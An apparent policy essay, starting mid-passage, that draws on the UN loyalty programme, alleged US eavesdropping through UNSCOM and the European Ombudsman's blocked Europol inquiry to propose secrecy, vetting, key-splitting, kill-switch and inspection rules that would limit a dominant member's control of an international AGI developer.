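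5. The board sends the Secretary-General an opinion, through the Secretary of State, on whether there is a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the American government.

The board's opinion was advisory, unlike a government's adverse finding under the EU and Euratom rules, so the Secretary-General could disregard it and keep the employee. But the board could withhold some of its reasons on security grounds, so he might have to judge an accusation he could not check. The programme also covered American staff whether or not they handled secrets, and it assessed their loyalty to the United States, not to the UN.

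Other organizations could join by arrangement with the State Department. One was UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, where Peter Duberg had worked since 1949. According to the International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation* (1956), the American representative to UNESCO sent Duberg a questionnaire in February 1953, which he did not answer. A year later he ignored another from the loyalty board. In June 1954 the board invited him to a hearing at the US embassy in Paris, and he refused on grounds of conscience.

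That July UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, an American, promised one-year renewals to all professional staff whose contracts were about to expire, if UNESCO needed them and they met its standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. He refused to renew Duberg's contract. In his letter, Evans mentioned suspicions and allegations "which may exist" and treated Duberg's failure to appear and dispel them as falling short of the required integrity, but he did not accuse Duberg of disloyalty. A majority of UNESCO's internal appeals board wanted Evans to reverse the decision, but he would not.

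Duberg lost his job before the board had given its advisory opinion. The Director-General had discretion over renewals and used it to penalize him for not cooperating with a national investigation.

### What the tribunals could and could not do

The eleven former UN employees took their cases to the organization's administrative tribunal, which awarded them a total of $179,420. The General Assembly, which would have to provide the money, asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay. The United States and Greece argued that it could, but France, Britain and the Netherlands disagreed, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Dismissals by UN* (1954).

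The International Court of Justice ruled against the American position by nine votes to three. According to the summary in its *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the Assembly had created a real court whose judgments bound the whole organization, and the Assembly's control of the budget did not give it the right to refuse a debt. The Assembly could still amend the tribunal's statute to allow reviews of its awards. A similarly titled case note, *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, records that the Assembly changed the statute as a result of the ruling.

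Duberg and three colleagues in the same position took their cases to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which handled UNESCO's staff disputes and ruled in their favour in 1955. In Britain, William Warbey, a member of parliament, asked the education minister to have the British representative on UNESCO's executive board request the Director-General's resignation, and the minister answered only "No" (Hansard, 1955).

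UNESCO's board challenged the tribunal's jurisdiction, but in 1956 the International Court of Justice ruled by ten votes to three that the tribunal had jurisdiction. The board had also asked whether the tribunal was competent to rule on the attitude a Director-General should take towards a member state's policies. According to the summary in the Court's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* (1956), the Court did not answer because in such cases it could consider only challenges to jurisdiction and serious procedural faults. The judgments in the employees' favor stood, but the Court never decided whether the head of an international organization may help one member enforce its loyalty policy.

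The programme continued. The World Health Organization still had a screening arrangement in 1984, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled on a challenge by David Ozonoff. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, the court held that specific terms of the order, as applied to applicants for jobs at the organization, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The ruling came after more than thirty years and relied on the constitution of the member that ran the programme. Citizens of a state with weaker courts could not count on similar protection.

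The loyalty programme undoubtedly existed and affected these careers. The judgments do not show that the US government used it to change UNESCO or UN decisions, but an American official who had watched colleagues lose their jobs would have had a reason to avoid displeasing that government.

### What American intelligence did inside UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid much of what the inspectors were looking for. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it asked governments for experts, photographs and listening equipment.

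Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who first led UNSCOM, later said that during an inspection in 1991, the commission's first year, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington until he stopped them. The most serious allegations concern two later eavesdropping operations, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other.

According to a news report archived by Global Policy Forum, UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first operation, which began in February 1996. The operation was meant to overhear the Iraqi units that moved and hid weapons material. According to Time, Israel's intelligence agency provided radio scanners, which inspectors at first carried in backpacks, and the British deciphered recordings.

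The public learned of this in January 1999. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, wrote that inspectors had helped collect intelligence that the United States used to undermine the Iraqi regime. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment in Iraq, but said that UNSCOM had requested it. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* adds that the United States reportedly gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The rest was valuable because the same Iraqi institutions guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein. The press also reported that this material helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes, but the administration did not confirm that.

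Gellman (1999) described a second operation, which he said American intelligence had hidden from UNSCOM. Until 1996, inspectors drove to weapons sites to collect tapes from surveillance cameras. UNSCOM then began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which American technicians installed and maintained. According to Gellman's sources, these technicians were intelligence operatives who had built hidden antennas into the stations to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. An UNSCOM inspector told him that the commission had no use for information about troop rotations.

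The United States already had access through the first operation. An American official told Gellman that Washington wanted a second source to avoid depending on a multinational body that might stop operating. Gellman's sources said that the CIA told Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, about the second operation so that headquarters would not interfere. It did not tell Ekeus or Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded him in 1997. James Moore, UNSCOM's director of operations and an American air force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the system's main designer over how little the designer disclosed, and Washington eventually recalled Moore.

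Ekeus did not believe the story because the relay stations stood outdoors in Iraq and Iraqi technicians kept taking them apart. He thought the technicians would have found anything unusual. The American government had denied in January that it placed agents on UN teams, but in March its spokesmen would neither repeat the denial nor confirm the report. The second operation therefore remains a detailed allegation based on anonymous officials and on classified documents that outsiders could not examine.

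According to Gellman, UNSCOM's technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission but could not trace them. British intelligence learned from an intercepted Iranian message that someone suspected an American listening operation at the UN's Baghdad headquarters. The British asked the US National Security Agency about this in May 1997 and got no explanation.

### What the reports did to the inspectorate

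These reports made it harder for UNSCOM to return to Iraq, though they did not end the inspections. Iraq had stopped those in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left just before the December air strikes. *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999) cites UN officials and diplomats who said the reports were hurting the inspection system's chances of survival. Some officials also feared for other UN disarmament work.

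Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, could not check for himself whether the allegations in the January article were true. UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, not to him, and it could see classified American intelligence that he and his staff could not. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), he said that he had only rumours, and that Butler had categorically denied them.

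Russia wanted the Security Council to replace Butler, according to RFE/RL, and France wanted a system that did not rely on officials lent by governments. That March, a UN panel similarly recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, as Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, and said that monitoring should serve only the Council's resolutions. Butler left at the end of June. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees.

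Butler blamed Iraq and a divided Security Council for UNSCOM's end. In an interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, he called the way Iraq and its friends had exploited the intelligence issue "a travesty". He had a point, since Russia, China and France already wanted to end the confrontation with Iraq. But the spying reports gave them a much better argument, and the American government had confirmed enough of the reports to make that argument hard to answer.

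No rule entitled the United States to use UNSCOM in this way. It could do so because UNSCOM borrowed staff and equipment from the US government, which had its own interests in Iraq, and, if Gellman's account is correct, because UNSCOM let that government build and maintain a system that nobody else fully understood.

### The report that the European Ombudsman could not read

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. In 2014 the United States, which is not an EU member, prevented Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, from reading an EU report about an EU agency.

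The report was about the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. Under a 2010 agreement, the US Treasury can obtain data about international payments from SWIFT, a Belgium-based network that carries messages between banks. Europol, the EU's police agency, must first check that each American request meets the agreement's conditions. A supervisory body of national data protection authorities audited Europol's checks in November 2011. It published a summary and kept the full report secret.

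A member of the European Parliament asked for the report, and Europol refused. O'Reilly, who had to judge whether the refusal was lawful, asked to inspect the document in confidence. Europol cooperated and agreed on security arrangements with her staff. But it also had to ask the United States for permission, under what the agreement called "technical modalities". According to the European Ombudsman's decision, these barred anyone from sharing information supplied by the US Treasury with EU member states or "other parties" without the Treasury's written consent.

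The United States refused, complaining that the supervisory body had written a classified report "without US knowledge or consent" and then published a summary without permission. It also said the need-to-know requirement was not met, as O'Reilly (2015) told a parliamentary committee in *Presentation by the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly*. A meeting with the American ambassador did not change its position, and she closed the inquiry in September 2014. It was the first such refusal in the office's twenty years.

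The European Commission had agreed to the modalities, but neither the Council of the European Union nor the European Parliament ever approved them. O'Reilly thought they were arguably still legally valid. She objected that officials had used a technical document to limit a power the Ombudsman held under EU law.

The Commission defended the rule by pointing out that all EU institutions treat the originator's consent as a basic principle of information security. The Ombudsman replied, in *The Ombudsman's response to the Commission's letter regarding Europol's refusal* (2015), that this was relevant to releasing a document to the public, whereas she had only asked to inspect it under a duty of confidentiality. She had a strong case, because a supplier with something to hide could choose its own inspectors if it were allowed to decide which of them needed to see its information.

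Nobody disputes that the United States refused. O'Reilly did not claim that the report should have been public, and she acknowledged that it might contain sensitive American data. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told EUobserver that it contained no intelligence, but outsiders could not check this without seeing the report. O'Reilly asked Parliament to consider better terms for future agreements and pointed out that the Commission could renegotiate the modalities, but she could not compel either institution to act.

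The refusal came from the US Treasury rather than a spy agency. Any department that supplies secrets can gain the same power if the receiving organization accepts originator control without exempting its own inspectors.

### What a strong member offers in return

Defenders of a strong member can fairly say that it usually brings something the organization needs, and UNSCOM is the best example. In 1995 the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraqi weapons programmes, helped reveal an elaborate effort to deceive inspectors. UNSCOM would have been foolish to rely on what Iraqi officials told it. Photographs from American U-2 aircraft, Israeli scanners and British codebreaking gave it some chance of finding what Iraq had hidden. UN resolutions had also expressly called on governments to provide intelligence.

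A strong member may also have good reasons for the rules it imposes, as the United States did after the Fuchs case. At the UN, the jurists thought that an organization should not employ people who were spying on one of its members, and Truman claimed in his order that the Secretary-General had accepted their advice. The loyalty board's test suited an international organization poorly, but the board offered a hearing, a lawyer and some of its reasons, none of which Euratom's 1958 regulation offered its officials.

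Smaller members often agreed to the arrangements. Most of NATO's members preferred American protection with American secrecy rules to having neither. The European Parliament approved the payment-tracking agreement, which was a bargain about fighting terrorism. An organization that refused all such help could stay independent but be unable to do its job.

Consent means less when those who give it do not know what they are agreeing to or lack the authority to agree. Ekeus and Butler approved one eavesdropping operation, but if Gellman is right, the United States used their inspectorate for another without their knowledge. The European Commission agreed to give up an inspection power that belonged to the Ombudsman. Britain knew what it was accepting when it adopted positive vetting, so the charge of foreign control is weakest in its case.

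### How the same methods would work in an AI developer

A state could use all four of these methods at an AI developer, and some would be more powerful there because of what the developer holds. Suppose state A has the best AI companies and the largest intelligence service among the members, and offers to join if the others adopt its security standards.

If A's vetting standard excludes people with close relatives in China, it will rule out many of the best researchers before anyone applies. A could also supply the tests used to decide whether a model has a hazardous capability. A would then influence what the developer may publish, even though it has only one vote on the council.

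Individual clearances would be harder to challenge than the UN's loyalty checks. UNESCO held little that was worth stealing, so a demand for loyalty looked political. An engineer at an AI developer might be able to copy the weights, so A would have a legitimate reason to investigate. But A could also report a doubt, without explaining it, about an engineer who had argued against its policy. The director might not be able to tell whether a report reflected a real security concern and, like Evans, might prefer not to quarrel with a powerful member.

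An intelligence service that used the developer as cover could gain more than any service is reported to have gained in Iraq. Ministries in every member state would ask the developer's model for help, perhaps to prepare for trade talks, check a draft military budget or look for flaws in a government network. Anyone who could read the stored requests would learn what each government was worried about. If A's technicians maintained the servers, A's intelligence service might value those records more than the model's weights, especially if A's own companies already had a comparable model.

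The Europol case shows how A could keep auditors out. A's intelligence service might lend the developer secret material for a cyberattack test, under a short technical agreement that bars the developer from sharing anything derived from the material with "other parties". The developer's safety auditors then write a report that quotes the test. If the auditors count as another party under the agreement, A can decide who reads their work. The clause in the Europol case also covered EU member states, so similar wording could keep the report from the council's delegates. An official could sign such an agreement long before anyone on the council noticed the problem.

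### Depending on one country for defence and hardware

A treaty-based AI developer would face a fifth danger if it depended on one country's security agency, data centres or chips. Nobody has run such a developer, so there is no direct example. The closest is Gellman's account of UNSCOM's cameras, in which the government that provided the equipment also provided the only people who fully understood it.

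The developer would probably need a government's help to protect against thieves working for a state, and few countries have an agency with the necessary experience. The US National Security Agency, which Brundage would consider for testing a joint project's defences, also breaks into foreign networks. If its testers found a serious flaw, they could keep it for their own use instead of reporting it, and the developer would not know.

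Continuous protection would require even more trust. An agency that watches for intruders needs sensors on the developer's network and people who can respond at any hour. At ten gigabits a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy. This developer's security team might make such a copy itself, although a good security team would normally be looking for transfers like that.

The state hosting the data centre would have a different kind of power. Immunities like CERN's would stop its police from entering without permission, but they would not oblige a utility to keep supplying electricity during a political dispute. The host could also claim that its own security required precautions, as CERN's protocol allows.

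The country that supplies the chips, A, could exert pressure without entering the building, by delaying the next delivery, denying spare parts or withholding software updates. It might never have to state the threat. If the council is due to vote on releasing a model that A wants to keep secret, and A's government has yet to approve an export licence for the next 50,000 chips, every delegate will understand that voting for release could put the licence at risk.

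A would also have something to lose, because the other members might hold most of the money and talent and could leave or build elsewhere if A abused its position. This threat restrains A most when A needs the joint developer. If A's own companies have equally good models, A would lose little if the project stalled, while the smaller members may have no alternative.

If UNSCOM had stopped trusting the American relay stations, it could in principle have gone back to collecting tapes by car. An AI developer could replace its security advisers in a few months, though it would have to assume that they remembered every weakness they had found. Replacing a data centre takes years, and the best chips might have no other supplier.

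## Rules for keeping hazardous AI secret under joint control

A treaty-based AI developer would probably need help from its strongest member's security services, so its founders would need rules that limit what that member gets in return. The most concrete proposal is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought. The paper includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organization that built the first global system of communications satellites. According to a copy posted on a forum under the title *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote the paper.

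### Nine founders

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information through the Five Eyes arrangement, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, and large companies could join later. The organization would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

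Member countries would need the organization's approval to train very large models outside it. Non-members would have to accept a similar limit or lose all AI-related trade. Without these limits, outsiders could catch up within a few months despite the secrecy. The rules would work only if China cooperated, since Chinese laboratories publish some of the best open models.

Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If technically feasible, the organization would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres.

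The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. The plan reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes are allocated by equity, but companies and private investors get no vote.

### What the United States could decide alone

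Most decisions need a simple majority of the vote, so the United States could pass them alone with its 52%. The draft lists major decisions that need two-thirds, including choosing the company that builds the model, deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding a would-be member and amending the treaty. Classification, security clearances and the hiring of security staff are not on the list. The United States could therefore decide what the developer keeps secret and who may see it, even if every other member objected.

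For major decisions it would need allies. With all eight other founders it would have 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than it needs. If one founder with an average share refused, the rest would have about 65% and would need votes from the later members.

But that count includes all the equity, and the draft doesn't say what happens to shares without votes. If companies and private investors bought the whole 23%, countries would hold only 77%. The United States would then have 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes, enough to make a major decision without any ally.

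The proposal's summary includes a second safeguard, missing from the draft treaty, that requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore need at least five of the other eight founders. Under the treaty text alone, it could join with later members holding 15% of the vote and outvote all eight, even to amend the treaty.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules as a precedent. The United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such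 a decision but not block it. In practice members made most decisions unanimously, and a new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

Forethought's treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat's members were renegotiating control of a satellite network, and a government with a majority in the only organization allowed to build the most advanced AI might be much less willing to give up that majority.

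### Why MacAskill proposes it, and his doubts

MacAskill puts political feasibility first. He assumes the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence than this. He also wants to give the developer a monopoly for at least a short time, so that it could slow down or pause at dangerous moments, and to prevent any one country from controlling AI far more capable than people. He expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than a single democracy, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks.

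He describes the proposal as work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power, and says that involving more countries could weaken information security. In a note to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about having any such project. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will speed up its own development only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make it behave as intended.

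### Bostrom's case for internationally owned companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to companies and let investors and governments around the world buy shares in them. In one example, no country could own more than about 20%. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalize it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

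His main argument is that property law already exists and has been tested many times, whereas a new treaty organization would be slow to set up and might not work. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would also own part of the company, giving them a personal reason to oppose its seizure. Rival governments could share in the profits instead of turning to racing or sabotage.

Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could protect its secrets. Its staff would come from all over the world, perhaps with diplomatic protection, and he asks how the laboratory could stop them from stealing code or models. A company, by contrast, has one host government, which can insist on vetting its technical staff. The Khan and Simm cases are reasons to take this argument seriously.

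But the same host could also control what the other owners learn. Bostrom notes that the United States issues defence companies' clearances, restricts what foreigners may be told, places officials in factories and can limit foreign investors' votes and access to information. A Dutch pension fund could own 5% of an AI company and collect its dividends without learning what the American government had ordered the company to hide. Bostrom would counter this with pledges, treaties and data centres abroad, and he reasonably notes that a purely American government project would give foreigners even less.

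His model suits governments that mainly want a share of the money. A government that wants to know what the newest system can do and have some say over it would still need something like a treaty.

### Who may classify a result

Forethought's draft doesn't specify who would classify documents, grant engineers security clearance or guard buildings, so the founders would have to add those rules. Making classification a major decision would go too far, because the developer would then need a two-thirds vote to keep a pathogen recipe secret. It would be better to count votes by country instead of by equity.

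Euratom's highest-grade rule lets any one member insist on secrecy once the Commission has started the procedure. The alternative is to require several members to ask. Suppose that each of nine members independently flags a harmless result with probability 0.1 and a truly hazardous one with probability 0.5. The results for three possible rules are:

| Members who must ask for secrecy | Harmless results locked up | Hazardous results caught |
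|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 23% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 91% |

If the developer produced 1,000 results and ten were hazardous, the one-member rule would classify about 606 harmless results and almost certainly all ten hazardous ones. The three-member rule would classify only about 52 harmless results but would miss, on average, nearly one of the ten hazardous ones. That tradeoff would be terrible if the missed result were a pathogen recipe, but fairly good if it were a software flaw that somebody could repair. The founders could let any one member classify work in biology and require three for most other subjects.

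Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why the one-member rule so often leads to mistakes. When any member of a group can act or block something alone, the member with the most extreme judgment decides the outcome. As one remedy, they suggest that each member assume its view will be decisive only if everyone else disagrees. A government about to block a paper would then ask whether it would still object if it learned that the other eight saw no danger.

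This is good advice for a government that cares only about the common good, as their model assumes, but it would not restrain a defence ministry that wanted to protect its own navy.

The three-member rule also has a weakness, because five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes and might share the same assessments. If those five always voted together while the other four judged independently, the rule would keep about 10% of harmless results secret instead of 5%. It would catch about 66% of hazardous results instead of 91%, because one mistaken assessment could remove five votes for secrecy. The founders could reduce this risk by having each government's experts record a judgment before they confer.

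Requiring three members to agree would stop the strongest one from classifying results by itself, but it would take time and spread information. A navy that wanted to keep a coating secret would have to explain the problem to two other governments. Any one member could perhaps delay publication for up to 60 days while it looked for support.

Voting rules don't help if the laboratory's managers never show a result to the members. The United States might also claim that its secrecy laws covered work done by an American contractor. Forethought's draft gives the organization ownership of that work, which would strengthen the other members' case but probably wouldn't settle the dispute.

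### When a secret should expire

A secrecy grade that nobody has to renew can last for decades, as Euratom's can. The founders of a joint AI organization could instead make every grade lapse on a set date unless enough members voted to extend it. A strong member could then no longer keep something secret simply by refusing to discuss it.

The length of secrecy could depend on how long each kind of material stays dangerous. A software flaw might be kept secret for 90 days, model weights for six months and a pathogen recipe for ten years. Any one member could renew the secrecy of the recipe.

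Members might also make secrecy harder to renew over time, much as Intelsat relaxed its voting requirement after 60 days. If keeping a result secret required the support of three members in the first year and four in the second, fewer than 1% of harmless results would remain secret. But on the same assumptions, about a quarter of hazardous results would not get the support of four members, so the rule is safe only for material that becomes less dangerous over time.

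Expiry dates also create work, because someone has to reread the old files, and a rushed office might let a dangerous file's grade lapse. So when a document's grade expires, someone should review it before anyone publishes it. Members could still keep their own copies secret under national law, but they could no longer stop the developer from releasing its copy.

### Splitting the key to the weights

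Forethought's plan to divide the weights among the founders would use threshold secret sharing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

The simplest version uses a straight line and needs two pieces to recover the secret. Suppose the secret is 7, and a computer picks the line y = 7 + 3x at random from those that pass through 7 at x = 0. It gives one person the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone can't work out the secret, because a line through their point could lead to any possible value.

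For six of nine, the computer uses a curve with six coefficients instead of a line with two:

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The secret is a₀, and the other coefficients are random. Each founder receives the value of q at a different point from 1 to 9. Six values determine the whole curve, but five fit every possible secret equally well. The computer does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which makes the claim about five values exactly true.

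The developer would encrypt the weights with an ordinary key and split only the key, so each founder would hold a few dozen bytes instead of terabytes. Doing the same with padlocks would take 126 locks, and each founder would need 56 keys.

Any four founders can block access, because it takes six of the nine pieces to recover the secret. The United States gets one piece, like New Zealand, so its 52% of the equity gives it no extra say over access. Three founders can lose their pieces without locking everyone out, and a thief who steals five learns nothing about the secret. The developer can regularly issue new pieces for the same secret, so that a thief can't combine one stolen this year with five stolen next year.

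The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election in 2025 because one of its three trustees lost his part of the decryption key and all three parts were needed, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association then decided to require only two of the three parts. Losing one part would no longer void an election, but two trustees could now collude to decrypt the votes without the third.

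Split keys protect a stored model from a founder that seizes the building, but they don't protect a model in use. Each time the owners use a key split by Shamir's method, a computer temporarily reassembles it, and whoever runs that computer might keep a copy. The chips then need the decrypted weights in memory for as long as the model is answering questions, which could be months. The weights also exist in usable form during training, before there is a finished model to encrypt.

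Unlocking a model protected by split keys might take days, because six governments would each have to approve it. That could be too slow if the developer needed the model to fight off a cyberattack, so split keys are most useful for backups, retired models and new models that the members have not yet agreed to deploy.

### Stopping a model in use

Kill switches are meant to let the other founders shut down the data centres if the United States took control of them. MacAskill thinks the United States might reject this, and passes on a milder suggestion in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

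Forethought doesn't say whether one founder could use a switch alone. If so, and if each founder had a 1% chance per year of using it by mistake, the developer would face almost a 9% chance of a needless shutdown every year. Hospitals or power companies that relied on the model might suffer badly.

Bostrom describes a more cautious system in which several countries regularly send signed messages to the data centres, and the computers keep running only as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the computers.

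Either system would make it harder for a host state to seize and keep a working model, but would not recover a copy the host had already made. A host with enough time might also alter the chips so that they stopped responding to the signals, unless inspectors noticed.

### Choosing the host state

Forethought puts half the computers in the United States, partly to persuade it to join and partly because electricity is cheaper there than in most of the likely founding countries. For controlling secrets, the location of the closed tier matters more than the overall split of computers between countries. The founders could put ordinary computing in the United States and train hazardous models elsewhere, such as in Canada or the Netherlands. American officials would then be unable to use their own police or secrecy laws against the facility where those models are trained.

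The treaty could also narrow the kind of exception that CERN's protocol gives its hosts. A host that took emergency security measures would have to tell every member within 24 hours, let their inspectors in, and end the measures after a week unless the council extended them.

The drawbacks are considerable. A small host country may need American or British help to defend the site against a major intelligence service, which would bring officers from those countries back inside. Using two sites avoids dependence on one government but gives thieves two places to attack. Any host country's army can still enter the building if its government is willing to break the treaty. The project would also depend on the same few chip suppliers as before.

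### Two checks, one decision and an appeal

Under EU and Euratom rules, an employee's own country can veto a clearance. A better rule for an AI developer would have two national security services check each candidate for the closed tier and let the developer decide. One would be the service of the candidate's own country, which has the candidate's police records. The developer would choose the other from a different member state.

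Vetting by two services would have helped in the Fuchs case, where the Americans relied on Britain's assurance. If each service independently had a 50% chance of noticing a real problem, at least one would notice it 75% of the time. But two services also raise more false alarms, so neither should have a veto. Each would send its findings and reasons to the developer's clearance panel. An engineer who was denied clearance could appeal to a small tribunal of cleared judges from several member states, who could see the evidence and overturn the decision. In Duberg's case, the Director-General could ignore the appeals board.

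The second check would take extra months and create a security risk, because a vetting file describes a person's debts, affairs and relatives abroad, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know before trying to recruit them. The second service should see only what it needs and return the file afterwards, though nobody could be sure it had kept no notes.

These rules would prevent a member state from ending an engineer's career with an unexplained objection. They wouldn't protect engineers from pressure on their families at home, and a government could still forbid its citizens to work for the developer. MacAskill lists such a ban as a threat other countries might use to get the United States to negotiate. Vetting could also miss someone who steals secrets, as Khan did.

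### Guards from different countries

The developer could avoid UNSCOM's reported dependence on one country's technicians by mixing the nationalities of its security staff. For example, it could limit each country to a third of the staff and require two people of different nationalities to approve any access to the weights or change to the monitoring system.

Ordinary two-person rules rely on two people being unlikely to be dishonest at the same time. That is a poor assumption if both take orders from the same intelligence service. Choosing people of different nationalities makes collusion harder, but a British and an American officer might still collude because their services already work together. A safer pair would include someone from a country outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

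The developer would lose some expertise, because a few countries train most of the people who can defend a network against a hostile state. It would also react more slowly at night if, for example, the only Japanese engineer on duty was ill. An emergency rule could let one person cut the connection to the outside world but not copy or move anything.

Guards also need a safe way to report pressure from their own governments. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for a purely American AGI project. A representative would speak for worried staff so that they could stay anonymous, and the channel would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. An international developer could use the same arrangement for a technician whose embassy had asked for a copy of the network plans.

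### The same information for every member

The developer should send every report on hazardous capabilities to all members at the same time. If one member sees test results first, it can prepare its position, and perhaps classify the results, before the others know they exist. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list.

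She takes a precedent from CRITIC, an American system set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the average delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. As of 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. A joint developer would need to run its own channel, because a member that operated the channel could delay or read the other members' warnings.

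Equal access increases the number of people who could leak a report. If each of the nine founders named ten officials, 90 people would see every report. Under the earlier assumption that each person has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of a leak would be about 0.9% a year. That is tolerable for test results, but members shouldn't receive copies of the weights. Their experts could instead test a model on the developer's premises.

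Members with equal information also wouldn't be equally able to use it, and any member could decide that the public ought to know. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Perhaps four governments knew its mechanism and kept it secret until staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked it out and published it in the late 1970s.

### Records of who used the model

Members would also want to know that none of them was secretly using the model for espionage or weapons research. The developer could log which government used the model, when, and how much computing power each use took. If it sent a copy of these records to every member each day, an administrator could not later erase an entry unnoticed.

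The questions themselves are more sensitive, so the developer could encrypt them and split the key among the founders. Investigators could then open a suspicious file only if six founders agreed. Even the basic records would reveal something. If they showed a finance ministry using the model all night before a trade meeting, the other side could guess why.

Logging would slow the service slightly and require a lot of secure storage. It would block the most convenient way for a member to misuse the official system and make it riskier for technicians to read other countries' requests. It would not record what someone did with a stolen copy on another computer.

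### Inspectors from every member

Most of these rules depend on someone checking that the developer follows them. Unlike Urenco's partners, each member of an AI developer should be able to name two or three cleared inspectors with access to every site, including those abroad. The inspectors could examine the logs, interview guards and read anything in the closed tier.

The treaty should expressly exempt the inspectors from originator control, which the United States used against O'Reilly. Any later technical agreement that limits their access should take effect only if the whole council approves it.

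Nine governments would then have people who knew the developer's weak points. To reduce the danger, inspectors could work in teams from at least three countries, read files on the premises and take no copies. Announced visits would disrupt the laboratory less, but some visits would have to be unannounced.

Inspectors can find an unexplained cable or a missing log much more easily than a flaw that someone built into a chip before delivery, and small countries may have few people who know how to look for such a flaw. The developer could pay for a shared technical team that worked only for the inspectors. Hastings-Woodhouse would also give a board of technical experts legal authority to stop the training of a new model, so it could act on the inspectors' findings without waiting for the governments to agree.

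### Getting the rules into the treaty

Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the split keys and kill switches, although its summary describes both. If the founders signed the draft as it stands, those protections would depend on later decisions, which an ordinary majority might be enough to make or cancel. The United States would hold such a majority.

The founders would do better to write the main safeguards into the treaty and require at least six of the nine to agree to any change. Details such as encryption methods and inspection schedules could go in an annex that is easier to update. Protecting the main safeguards this way would make them slower to fix if they turned out badly, and it couldn't stop a member from leaving and keeping the computers on its territory.

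The United States would have to accept much less control than Forethought's draft offers it. MacAskill suggests that the other founders form a coalition before they approach Washington. Together they could offer money, talent and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment. Their bargaining position is strongest before they sign the treaty, because they will have much more to lose by walking away once the developer has built its data centres and trained a valuable model.
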